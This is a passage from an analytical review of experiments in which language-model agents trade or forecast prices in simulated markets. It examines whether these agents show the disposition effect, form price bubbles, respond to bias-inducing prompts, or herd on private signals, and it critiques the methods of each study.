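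Agents can agree and still be wrong, so low volume among copies of one model can hide a large shared mistake. Llama 3.1 70B's agents produced the worst prices of all, but their wealth typically differed from the average by less than 6 units. Low volume is also a poor guide to how much the same agents would trade with other models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the variance of wealth was about 4 when its agents traded among themselves and 436 in mixed markets.

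### Whether agents sell winners too early

Ouyang and Sui also report a disposition effect. They counted an agent as holding a gain if the last price was above the average price it had paid. Agents with a gain were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be net sellers, after controls for the agent, the round and the market.

The agents received their first four shares free, so the experimenters had to assign those shares a purchase price, and they chose 14, the fundamental value. For an agent that had bought no more shares, a "gain" therefore meant that the price was above the fundamental value. A sensible investor would sell at 18 because the share is worth 14, but the test would record that sale as a disposition effect.

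Ouyang and Sui controlled for each agent's average price forecast. If agents sold only because they expected the price to fall, the disposition effect should have disappeared. The effect shrank from 3.9 to 3.3 points with the full controls, and from 5.0 to 1.6 points without the controls for round and market.

The control deals with only part of the objection, because an agent can have a good reason to sell even if it expects no fall. At a price of 20, the average dividend yields 3.5 per cent a round, while cash pays 5, so an agent that expects the price to stay at 20 should sell. An agent that expects it to stay at 14 has no such reason, because the dividend then also yields 5 per cent. In the first half of the market, the forecasts also don't reach the final round, after which every share is exchanged for 14, so they may miss a fall that the agent expects later. A better test would compare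 agents that had paid different prices but were in the same market and the same round. Overpricing would be the same for all of them, so it could not explain any remaining difference in their selling.

Ouyang and Sui write that the bias appears in every model, but their estimates pool all the models. DeepSeek V3's agents can hardly have contributed to those estimates, since a price that stays at 14 gives them no gains to sell.

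Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, told three models that they had bought ten shares at 300 and asked for one order at a new price. GPT-4o sold in 97 of 100 trials when the price had risen to a record high, and bought in 90 of 100 when it had fallen to a record low. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B also mostly sold at a gain and bought at a loss. But the models could not choose to hold, so the experiment could not show whether they would have kept a losing position. The prompt also included an instruction to balance the portfolio, which is a reason to sell after a rise and buy after a fall.

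Yee and Koh reached the opposite conclusion. Their models had a "disposition ratio" of 0.06, and at most 0.21 when prompts described a biased investor, compared with 1.60 for people. They attribute this to the models' lack of emotional attachment to what they own. But the 0.06 figure comes from a prompt that asked for rational behaviour, so it isn't the models' default. If the ratio compares how readily investors sell winners and losers, as the human figure suggests, an unbiased investor would score 1, and 0.06 would mean a strong preference for selling losers.

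A simpler test is to ask a model which of two holdings to sell. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a version that swaps which asset has gained and which has lost, to cancel out any preference for one of them. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that leading models show a disposition effect when given this kind of choice. This doesn't mean selling the winner is a mistake, since a model might reasonably expect its price to fall back.

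*Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?* describes a task that Weber and Camerer devised for people in 1998 and that removes this excuse. Each asset has a constant but unknown chance of rising. An asset that has risen often is probably one of the better ones, so the right policy is to keep winners and sell losers.

Records of live trading also leave it unclear whether the agents show a disposition effect. Many of the DXAP positions that rose after entry still closed at a loss, but Barton and colleagues' figures don't show whether the agents held them for too long or sold before the peak. The evidence for this effect is therefore much weaker than the evidence for extrapolation.

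### Changing the behaviour with a prompt

Ouyang and Sui next added instructions to every agent's prompt that encouraged or discouraged each of the twenty kinds of reasoning. The table shows the results for seven kinds, compared with 16.96 under the ordinary prompt. These figures are almost certainly average prices, although the paper's text calls them reasoning scores, which run only from 0 to 1. An asterisk marks a difference from 16.96 that is unlikely to be due to chance.

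| Kind of reasoning | Price when encouraged | Price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that this time is different | 22.53* | 14.91* |
| Following price momentum | 22.28* | 15.44* |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02* | 15.44* |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73* |
| Following the crowd | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Selling winners and keeping losers | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Fearing losses more than valuing gains | 14.09* | 16.80 |

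Under the ordinary prompt, the average price was 2.96 above the fundamental value. A prompt that discouraged extrapolation cut this to 0.73, and one that encouraged agents to believe that this time was different raised it to 8.53. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require commercial trading agents to include instructions against extrapolation.

However, the most effective instruction made the agents more biased. Encouraging them to fear losses brought the price within 0.09 of the fundamental value, closer than any attempt to make them more rational. A market can apparently reach the right price because one bias offsets another, so a correct price is poor evidence that the traders are unbiased.

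These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who argue that prompts do little to reduce extrapolation and that only further training corrects it. Bini and colleagues likewise found that telling a model to act as a rational investor helped only modestly. The results probably differ because Ouyang and Sui's agents knew the fundamental value, and the instructions could direct them back to it. For example, the instruction against following momentum told agents to prioritize the constant fundamental value. Nobody knows the fundamental value of a real share, so the same instruction would probably work less well outside the laboratory.

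Prompts can also fail to produce a bias that experimenters want. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) had 32 agents trade five American shares at 2024 prices. Each agent followed either price trends or company accounts, and could switch styles every ten trading days. The experimenters assigned four traits in every combination, so that half of the agents had each trait, and checked whether the agents with a trait switched as behavioural finance predicts. They repeated the simulated year with four models.

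| Trait in the prompt | Predicted behaviour | Models that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Keep the current style after poor results | All four |
| Herding | Switch to the more popular style | Qwen-2.5 72B |
| Sensitivity to relative wealth | Switch when the other style has earned more | GPT-4o mini |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | Switch to company accounts when prices look wrong | None |

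The two results that appeared in a single model are weak. Each had a p-value of 0.04, and about one in sixteen tests would reach that level by chance. The loss-aversion result is much stronger statistically, but its score is crude because it counts any fall in returns from one ten-day period to the next as a loss. An agent that gained 5 per cent and then 3 per cent was therefore scored as loss-averse if it kept its style.

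Simple rule-based traders showed all four patterns in the same test, which suggests that the method can detect them. Without the traits, GPT-4o mini's agents showed no differences between groups, but this was inevitable because the groups were then random. The experiment therefore tests whether models can act out a bias on request, and does not show which biases they have by default.

In these studies, prompts about losses had clearer effects than prompts about following the crowd. Loss prompts had clear effects in Ouyang and Sui's markets and in all four of Li, Wan and colleagues' models. When the prompt described a rational investor, Yee and Koh's models treated a loss as 1.12 times as important as an equal gain. A prompt describing a loss-averse investor raised this to 3.00, above the human figure of about 2.25. Prompts about following the crowd barely moved prices in Ouyang and Sui's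 markets and had no clear effect on three of the four models that switched styles. An owner can probably make an agent cautious by prompting it, but prompts may not give a researcher a realistic crowd of investors.

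## Whether markets of language models produce price bubbles

When agents buy because they expect a price to keep rising, they push it up and give other trend followers reason to expect further increases. This can lead to a bubble, a sustained rise in price far above fundamental value. Some markets of language models produce enormous bubbles and others almost none, partly because of differences in the models and the experiments.

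### Bubbles in human laboratory markets

Economists study bubbles in the laboratory because they can set the fundamental value there. In the best-known experiment, which Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published in 1988, people traded a share that paid dividends for a limited number of rounds. They knew the odds of each dividend and could calculate what the share was worth, yet prices often climbed well above that value and then crashed.

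Some traders may have been confused about the asset's fundamental value. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) cites later experiments in which such confusion was a major cause of bubbles, though finance professionals produced them too and trading experience did not prevent them. *Institutionalization in Efficient Markets* (2016) describes another explanation, the "greater fool" theory, in which traders know they are overpaying but expect to resell to someone who will pay even more.

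In 2008 Cars Hommes and colleagues published an experiment with no trading at all. Six people acted as advisers to pension funds, and their only task was to forecast a share's price for about 50 rounds. A computer then set each round's price from their forecasts of the next one:

p = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 comes from the 5 per cent interest earned on cash. The participants knew both figures but not the formula. They earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the price, and none if they missed by 7 or more.

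The fundamental value was 3 / 0.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60, so the forecast comes true. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is only 103 / 1.05 = 98.1, and if they then all forecast 98.1, the next price is 96.3. Subtracting 60 from both sides of the formula gives the general rule:

p − 60 = (average forecast − 60) / 1.05

A price above 60 therefore drifts back down unless forecasts keep rising. For the price to be 100, people must forecast 102 for the next round. For that forecast to come true, they must then forecast 104.1, and so on. Economists call this path a rational bubble because every forecast on it is correct. The gap between the price and 60 grows by 5 per cent a round, so a price of 100 would take about 65 rounds to reach 1,000, the highest forecast the software accepted.

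Bubbles peaked much faster in human markets. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) report that five of the six human markets formed bubbles, which took about 16 rounds on average to peak. The highest price averaged about 790 across all six markets. The bubbles nearly always grew too fast to be rational bubbles, which suggests that people were extrapolating the trend.

### Trading markets that stayed near fundamental value

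*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models in a market where participants did trade. The share had a constant fundamental value of 14, and the experimenters bought it back at that price after 30 rounds. *Dissecting AI Trading* later used the same share. The experimenters ran three markets of 20 identical agents for each of six models, and 19 markets with people, who received similar instructions.

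The table shows how far the price typically was from 14 (the square root of the average squared gap) and how closely its movements matched those of the average human market.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | Correlation with human prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | −0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | −0.11 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | 0.56 |
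| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 0.49 |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | 1.00 |

All six models kept the price much closer to 14 than people did. *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, by Henning and Camerer, reports that prices in human markets with this design often reach about three times the fundamental value before crashing.

Only Claude and GPT-4o fit well with Henning and colleagues' conclusion that the models generally priced the share in a "textbook-rational" way. Grok-2's agents produced a small bubble and a crash, and the price in GPT-3.5's market rose steadily without crashing. Gemini 1.5 Pro's agents let the price fall well below 14, although anyone who bought at those lower prices and held the share could expect to earn more than by holding cash.

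Within a market, the agents' portfolios typically differed by only 5 to 7 units, less than people's did. This similarity could help prevent bubbles, since a bubble needs some traders to buy at a high price and others to sell to them. GPT-3.5's price still rose, however.

Henning and colleagues then put four agents from each model into the same market and ran it three times. The price stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a bubble in the other, with a lower peak than in human markets. At the end, the models' average portfolios ranged from 669 units for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large. An agent that never traded could expect about 674 from interest, dividends and the final payment, so 30 rounds of trading made little difference to their average wealth.

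Four of the models also forecast the price more accurately than people did. On average, people's forecasts for the current round were too low by 1.54, those of Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok-2 were off by less than a third of a unit, and GPT-3.5's were too high by 2.41. The four models' accuracy is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because a price that barely moves is easy to forecast.

### Fifteen models in the forecasting market

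Saxena and colleagues repeated the forecasting experiment with language models and got much larger bubbles. They ran between 6 and 20 markets per model, each with six agents running on that model. The agents' instructions were almost identical to those given to humans. They counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three rounds.

The last column of the table gives the share of forecasters whose errors followed a detectable pattern, such as consistently forecasting too high.

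| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble (%) | Average peak price | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds to fall by half | Biased forecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 100 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 75 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 | 83 |
| o3 | 100 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 22 |
| People | 83 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 | 69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 40 |
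| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 95 | – | – | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 78 | – | – | 98 |
| OLMO-Instruct | 0 | 77 | – | – | 95 |
| R1-Qwen | 0 | 73 | – | – | 79 |
| R1-Llama | 0 | 67 | – | – | 87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 66 | – | – | 81 |
| Gemma | 0 | 61 | – | – | 94 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 61 | – | – | 25 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 | 60 | – | – | 3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 | 60 | – | – | 0 |

Five models formed bubbles in at least some markets. Prices stayed at or very near 60 in the markets of GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini models. The other seven formed no bubbles, but at least 79 per cent of their agents made biased forecasts, so a stable price did not mean that the agents understood the market.

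o3 formed a bubble every time, but few of its agents were measurably biased, and only 17 per cent of its bubbles grew detectably faster than a rational bubble. A rational bubble that peaked at 810 after eight rounds would have had to start at about 570, nearly ten times the fundamental value. It is more likely that o3's price rose in a few large jumps, so the statistical test had too little data.

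Saxena and colleagues propose that bubbles are most common among models of middling capability, because weak models can't extrapolate an accelerating trend and strong ones calculate that the share is worth 60. To test this, they scored each model on three maths and science benchmarks. They also gave every model the same price history, which rose from 53.65 to 67.47, and asked for a forecast. The models that formed bubbles mostly had middling scores and forecast large further rises.

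The Qwen models fit the pattern. Markets of the 7-billion-parameter model produced no bubbles, those of the 14-billion one always did, and those of the 32-billion one did 40 per cent of the time. But o3, a strong reasoning model, also formed a bubble every time. It is also hard to separate capability from other differences in training with only fifteen models, which come from different companies and generations.

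Saxena and colleagues ran a more controlled test by turning Qwen3-14B's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, on or off. Bubbles formed in all 20 markets with reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off, although 90 per cent of the agents without reasoning were still biased. When the researchers left reasoning off but told the agents to consider accelerating trends, such as exponential growth, bubbles formed in 52 per cent of 40 markets. So reasoning probably caused bubbles by helping the model extrapolate more aggressively.

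More reasoning mostly improved forecasts of real events, where the forecast does not affect the outcome, but here the forecasts set the price. If five agents expect a steep rise, the price will probably rise steeply, and the sixth will earn more points by forecasting the rise than by forecasting 60.

### When different models share a market

If the strongest models stay at 60, markets might become more stable as models improve, but that depends on how the strong models act when other traders are less sensible. Saxena and colleagues tested this in a market with one agent for each of six models: Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think, R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Only Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had formed bubbles on their own.

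The price formula gives some reason to expect stability. If two trend followers forecast 80 and the other four agents forecast 60, the average forecast is 66.7 and the price is 66.3. The price rises much less than the trend followers predicted, so the trend should fade unless other agents join them.

In 50 runs of the same market with other agents, 52 per cent formed a bubble, including 12 per cent in which prices were fairly calm for the first 25 rounds. Prices stayed calm throughout in 30 per cent of the runs, and 18 per cent had noticeable swings but no bubble. Lowering the randomness of the models' answers did not make the outcome predictable.

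Some prices were so high that Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini must have stopped forecasting 60. If both had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 655, even if the other four had forecast the maximum of 1,000.

Saxena and colleagues put each of these two models into a market with five Qwen3-14B agents to see how its forecasting changed. Both models started by forecasting 60 and switched to following the trend once their forecasts stopped earning points. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, at first blending the fundamental value with the trend. Gemini-3-Flash soon began predicting the other agents' forecasts and used those predictions to work out the price.

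| Sixth agent | Its average points per round | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini-3-Flash earned more points than GPT-5 Mini and made the bubbles sharper, mainly by speeding up the crash, while GPT-5 Mini slowed the rise. Neither model prevented a bubble in any run.

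Saxena and colleagues overstate their result when they describe Gemini-3-Flash as exploiting the Qwen agents. Agents earned points for accurate forecasts, so one agent's points did not come from another's. The Qwen agents averaged 388 points a round alongside Gemini-3-Flash and 406 alongside GPT-5 Mini, a small difference. Gemini-3-Flash itself scored far below the 1,300 points that a perfect forecast earned. The experiment does show that a model can identify the fundamental value and still have a good reason to forecast something else.

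### Whether the models recognise the experiment

The human experiment was published in 2008, so the models' training data may include descriptions of it. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which its instructions did not contain. When Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions and asked where the text came from, o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified the original paper. Gemini-2.5-Flash did not identify the paper but described its main result. The other ten models showed no sign of recognising the experiment.

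None of the models gave the correct details. When asked how high the bubbles went, they usually answered between 100 and 300, far below the true peaks. Saxena and colleagues conclude that memory did not drive their main results.

That conclusion is reasonable for Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think and o3-mini, which formed the largest bubbles and showed no sign of knowing the experiment. It is less certain for the three models that stayed at 60, because all of them recognised the paper or its result, compared with only two of the other twelve. Stronger models are more likely both to remember an obscure paper and to calculate 3 / 0.05, so it is hard to tell which kept the price at 60. Recognising the paper was not enough to prevent a bubble, since o3 also knew it and formed one every time. A new experiment with an unfamiliar price formula would better test whether strong models stabilise a market.

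### Assigned roles and the hope of resale

In Lopez-Lira's simulated stock market, the agents all ran on GPT-4o but had different roles. The share paid an average dividend of $1.40 a round and cash earned 5 per cent, so the fundamental value was $28. The paper gives results for two markets, neither of which had a final buyback. Each had two ordinary investors, two optimists, two speculators and two market makers (traders who offer both to buy and to sell, and profit from the gap between the two prices).

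When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28 within 15 rounds. When it started at $56, it stayed well above $28 throughout, and many agents' estimates of the share's value also stayed high. Lopez-Lira suggests that the agents correct underpricing better than overpricing.

A simpler explanation is that each market had two optimists and no pessimists. Optimists help a low price rise and stop a high one from falling. The outcome may also vary from run to run. A sample prompt in the paper shows a market that also started at $56 but dropped to $28 one round later.

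In that example, the speculator correctly calculated that the share was worth $28. It then predicted that the price would stay at $29 and offered to sell at $29.50. Lopez-Lira found that agents followed their assigned strategy even when it lost money, so the prompts can largely determine whether such a market overprices the share.

A trader who knows an asset's fundamental value may still pay more than that, hoping to resell at a higher price. *The Bubble Game* (2013) isolates this motive with an asset that everyone knows is worthless and that traders can buy one after another. If the price has no limit, nobody can be sure of being last, and buying can be rational for everyone. If there is a limit, a trader who could buy at the highest price refuses because she knows nobody will pay more. The trader before her can foresee this and refuses too, and so on back to the first trader.

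The limit of 1,000 in the forecasting market works in a similar way. Once perfectly rational forecasters discovered it, they would know the rise had to end, and the price would drop straight to 60. Neither people nor models behaved like this. Human prices took about 3 rounds to fall by half and o3-mini's took nearly 14.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a bubble. Henning and colleagues saw bubble-like behaviour in Mistral Large's markets, where the price was typically within 2.4 units of 14. Saxena and colleagues required a price of five times the fundamental value. That standard would exclude even a human market that peaked at three times the fundamental value, and it excluded GPT-4o mini's average peak of 95 for a share worth 60. The seven biased models in the forecasting market may therefore be closer to Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 than the labels suggest.

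The definition can't explain prices above 900, though. The most important difference is probably how each market sets its price. In the trading markets, an agent that judges the price too high can sell its shares, which pushes the price down, and any remaining shares are bought back at the end for a known price of 14. In the forecasting market, agents can't sell anything and there is no buyback. They earn points only by predicting the price, so they do best to join a bubble once it has started.

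The agents also had different information about the fundamental value. The prompt in *Dissecting AI Trading* stated it, and in Henning and colleagues' markets the final payment of 14 was a strong clue. In the forecasting market, the agents had to think of dividing the dividend by the interest rate. But this information isn't enough to prevent mispricing, which still ranged from almost none to more than 10 units in *Dissecting AI Trading*, depending on the model.

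A single test is a poor basis for calling a model stable or prone to bubbles, because a model that does badly in one market may do better in another. GPT-4o mini was among the worst models in *Dissecting AI Trading*, but it overpriced the share only moderately in the forecasting market. It may have been too weak at extrapolation to start a large bubble when its forecasts alone set the price.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments looked stable because the agents in them were too alike. Variety made outcomes less predictable in Saxena and colleagues' own mixed market, but bubbles also formed without it. Four of their models produced one every time they traded only with copies of themselves. In Henning and colleagues' mixed markets, prices stayed near 14 in two runs out of three.

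Markets of language models can also misprice things without a bubble. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Economic theory predicts that trades will settle at the price where supply equals demand, but the traders have to discover that price through their offers. The models' prices approached it less reliably than people's did. Models therefore seem to price shares better than people when the prompt gives them the value or an easy way to calculate it, but not when they have to learn the right price from other traders.

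## Whether the agents follow one another

An agent that buys into a rising market may be copying the traders who pushed the price up, or it may only be reacting to the price. The bubble experiments can't distinguish between the two because they gave the agents no private information to ignore. To detect herding, experimenters need to give each trader private information and see whether the trader still uses it after watching others trade.

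### A market with private signals

Avery and Zemsky (1998) introduced a widely used model of such a market in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, and Cipriani and Guarino (2009) turned it into an experiment in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader can receive a private signal, either white or blue. The signal is white 70 per cent of the time if the asset is worth 100, and blue 70 per cent of the time if it is worth 0, so white is good news and blue is bad news.

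The traders act one at a time. Each can buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing, and everyone sees the earlier trades but not the signals behind them. A computerised market maker takes the other side of every trade and sets the price at the asset's expected value, given the trades so far.

The price starts at 50. Suppose everyone knows that every trader has a signal. A buy then reveals a white signal, which multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 0.7 / 0.3 = 7/3. After two buys the odds are 49 to 9, and the price is 84.5. If the third trader has a blue signal, it multiplies her odds by 3/7, which cancels one of the two buys. She values the asset at 70, less than the price, so she should sell. Because the price already reflects earlier traders' signals after any series of trades, herding is never profitable in this market.

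Herding can be profitable if the market maker doesn't know whether there is any news. In this version, there is only a 15 per cent chance that something has happened to change the asset's value. If nothing has happened, the asset is worth 50 and all the traders are noise traders, who buy, sell or do nothing at random. If something has happened, 95 per cent of the traders have a signal.

The market maker therefore gives each trade only a 0.15 × 0.95 = 14 per cent chance of coming from an informed trader, and moves the price very little. But a trader with a signal knows that something has happened, so she can learn much more from the same trades. One buy multiplies the odds by

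- (0.7 × 0.1425 + 0.2858) / (0.3 × 0.1425 + 0.2858) = 1.17 for the market maker
- (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.0167) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.0167) = 2.26 for the informed trader

where 0.2858 and 0.0167 are the chances of a random buy by a noise trader. After two buys, the market maker's odds are 1.38 and the price is 57.9. The informed trader's odds are 5.11. A blue signal cuts them to 2.19, so she values the asset at 68.6. She should buy even though her own signal is bad.

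| Buys so far | Price if news is certain | Value to a trader with a bad signal | Price if news is uncertain | Value to a trader with a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 49.2 |
| 2 | 84.5 | 70.0 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

This kind of herd doesn't last. Once traders buy regardless of their signals, their trades reveal nothing more, and a trader with a bad signal still values the asset at 68.6. But the price keeps rising slowly, and after three more buys it reaches 69.0, so she should sell. Avery and Zemsky conclude that such herding need not distort prices much. Serious mispricing becomes possible when the market is also unsure how good the traders' information is.

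### How often professionals herd

Cipriani and Guarino ran both versions with 32 finance professionals in London. Before learning their signals, participants had to state what they would do if the signal was white and what they would do if it was blue. This makes herding directly visible, because a trader who would buy either way is ignoring the signal.

The professionals seldom herded when news was certain. They herded more when it was uncertain, but less than the theory predicts. Some traded against the crowd whatever their signal, which economists call contrarian behaviour, and some chose not to trade at all. An earlier experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, reported in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, also found contrarian trades and abstention where the theory predicted neither.

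Herding of this kind seems to occur in real markets too, though not very often. *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* fitted a similar model to trades in the stock of one American company, Ashland, during 1995. It estimated that 2 per cent of buyers and 4 per cent of sellers were herding, with much higher percentages on some days.

### Four models in the same market

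In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the experiment with four language models in place of the professionals. Each market had eight traders and lasted eight rounds, as in the human version. Hansen and Lee ran four markets per model under each set of rules. In every round, each agent read the price, past trades and its own earlier reasoning, then stated an action for each signal.

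The table shows how often traders followed both signals (buying on white and selling on blue) and how often they would have made the same trade whatever the signal. In most of the remaining cases, the trader followed one signal and did nothing on the other, or never traded.

| Traders | News certain: followed both signals (%) | News certain: same trade either way (%) | News uncertain: followed both signals (%) | News uncertain: same trade either way (%) |
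|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 46 | 19 | 51 | 12 |
| Average of the four models | 61 | 9 | 97 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71 | 18 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37 | 18 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98 | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Nova Pro | 38 | 0 | 89 | 0 |

None of the models herded. Whenever an agent would have made the same trade whichever signal it received, it traded against the crowd. The models also never bought on bad news and sold on good news, which the professionals did in 3 per cent of decisions when news was certain. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI agents are "averse to herding" and that using them more widely could lead to fewer bubbles.

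The models differ only slightly from people in how often they herd, because most of the professionals' cascade trades weren't herding either. In a revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) used simulations to estimate how many of these trades were. About 5 per cent of the professionals' decisions were herding when news was certain and about 6 per cent when it was uncertain, compared with none of the models' decisions. Another 9 per cent of the professionals' decisions were contrarian when news was certain.

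The models' lead over the professionals when news was certain also depends on which markets Hansen and Lee ran. When they ran ten markets instead of four, the models followed both signals in 45 per cent of decisions, about the same as the professionals. The models made the same trade whichever signal they received in 20 per cent of decisions, slightly more than the professionals' 19 per cent. The models' trades in these cases were all still contrarian. Eight agents running on one model tend to respond alike to the same history, so four markets provide little more than 32 separate situations per model.

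### Why the agents ignored the crowd

Judging by their written reasons, the agents usually took a shortcut and valued the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, which is correct only if nobody else has traded. Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify the reasons, and it found this calculation in about 63 per cent of them. Only 10 to 24 per cent mentioned the price trend or earlier trades.

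The shortcut explains the contrarian trades. In one market with certain news, the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales. An agent with a blue signal calculated that the asset was still worth 30 and concluded that buying was profitable. But the low price reflected the bad signals of earlier sellers, and adding the agent's own blue signal to those gives a value of about 7.

It also explains why the models seemed so much more consistent when news was uncertain. The price then moves so slowly that it doesn't pass 70 until buys outnumber sells by six. Between 30 and 70, an agent that ignores the crowd will always buy on white and sell on blue. The score of 97 per cent and the contrarian trades therefore largely come from the same mistake. Hansen and Lee call following one's signal "rational", but they calculate that herding would have been more profitable in 37 per cent of these decisions.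 The models missed every one of these opportunities, and the professionals missed most of theirs.

One such opportunity came when the price was 61.77, after four buys and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it would have sold after a blue signal. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought with either signal.

Llama 3 is an exception. It followed its signal almost every time, even though its explanations rarely contained the calculation and mentioned the crowd more often than the other models' did. The revised paper adds a warning that a model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision, although the Claude models' reasons matched their trades well.

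### Telling the agents when herding pays

Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the prompt told the agents whenever the formula favoured herding, for example that it was optimal to "follow the herd and buy regardless of the signal". They intended this to represent a firm that tunes its agents for profit. With uncertain news, the agents herded profitably in 47 per cent of decisions, although herding was optimal in 82 per cent. Hansen and Lee attributed the gap to remaining reluctance to herd.

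The results for each model suggest something different:

| Model | Decisions where herding was reported as optimal (%) | Decisions to make the same trade either way (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Nova Pro | 87.5 | 0.0 |

Three of the models appear to have followed the instruction almost every time, while Nova Pro followed one signal and did nothing on the other. In another version, where the price stayed at 50 throughout, the same three models herded at every opportunity and Nova Pro herded at about a quarter of them. The supposed reluctance of AI agents to herd therefore comes mostly from Nova Pro.

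The prompt probably gave wrong instructions in some rounds, recommending that agents ignore the signal when this didn't pay, and the agents complied. Under Hansen and Lee's formula, herding can't pay until one side leads by two trades, which can't happen before the third round. Herding can therefore pay in at most six of the eight rounds, or 75 per cent, but the table gives 87.5 per cent for three models. Hansen and Lee also classify some of the resulting trades as contrarian, or as made when buys and sells were equal.

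The agents' expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15.0 lire, the experiment's currency. This is probably an overestimate, because the formula treats every past trade as evidence of the trader's signal, including trades by agents that had ignored theirs.

### Swapping the colours

When Hansen and Lee replaced white and blue signals, colours that mean little to a trader, with green for good and red for bad, the average results hardly changed. When they made red good and green bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good news. The prompt defined both colours clearly, so the model must have relied on what red and green usually mean to traders.

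The other models reacted differently. When the news was certain, Llama 3 followed both signals in 17 per cent of decisions, down from 98 per cent. Nova Pro still followed both signals every time the news was uncertain, but when the price was fixed at 50, it always followed one and did nothing on the other. Claude 3.7, which wrote out extended reasoning before answering, was hardly affected.

When the colours were swapped, Llama 3 also followed the crowd regardless of its own signal in 14 per cent of decisions when news was certain, 36 per cent when it was uncertain and 88 per cent when the price was fixed. No other model herded substantially unless told to. Llama may not have been imitating other traders, though. Some of its explanations were optimistic about green even though green was the bad signal, and an agent that sees both colours as good news will buy either way. Other explanations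 did cite the rising price and earlier buys.

Other changes mattered much less. Hansen and Lee told the agents that they were driven partly by greed and fear, made the lira worthless or worth a million pounds, and extended the markets to 20 rounds. The agents still almost never herded. Their lack of response to the persona fits other experiments, in which prompts about following the crowd had little effect on prices or trading styles.

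### Whether this is overconfidence

An agent that ignores the crowd may be trusting its own information too much. When the price was 61.77, an agent with a blue signal was 70 per cent sure that the asset was worthless. Given the earlier trades, the chance was only about 17 per cent. This overconfidence led the agent to sell an asset it should have bought.

Ignoring other traders makes an agent overconfident when they disagree with it, but the same shortcut can make it underconfident when they agree. When the price was 15.52, an agent with a blue signal was again 70 per cent sure that the asset was worthless, although the actual chance was about 93 per cent.

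Hansen and Lee's agents knew that their signals were 70 per cent accurate and used that figure correctly, but they gave no weight to what other people's trades revealed. Ann and Bob did make this kind of inference, turning down an even-money bet because each worked out what the other's acceptance meant. Ignoring other people's trades differs from the overprecision in theories of trading volume, where investors overestimate how accurate their own information is. Varying the accuracy of the signals could separate the two errors. An overprecise agent would treat a weak signal as a strong one, while an agent that only ignores others would give each signal its proper weight.

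Ignoring the crowd costs the agent money but can help the market. If every trader follows their own signal, each trade adds new information to the price. In simulations of 100 rounds, Hansen and Lee found that prices moved quickly to the asset's true value when traders did this. Prices converged even faster in the typical run when traders herded whenever it was profitable, but in a few runs the price ended up almost 100 units from the true value. A cascade can start from misleading signals, and two informed traders in a row will both have the wrong signal 9 per cent of the time.

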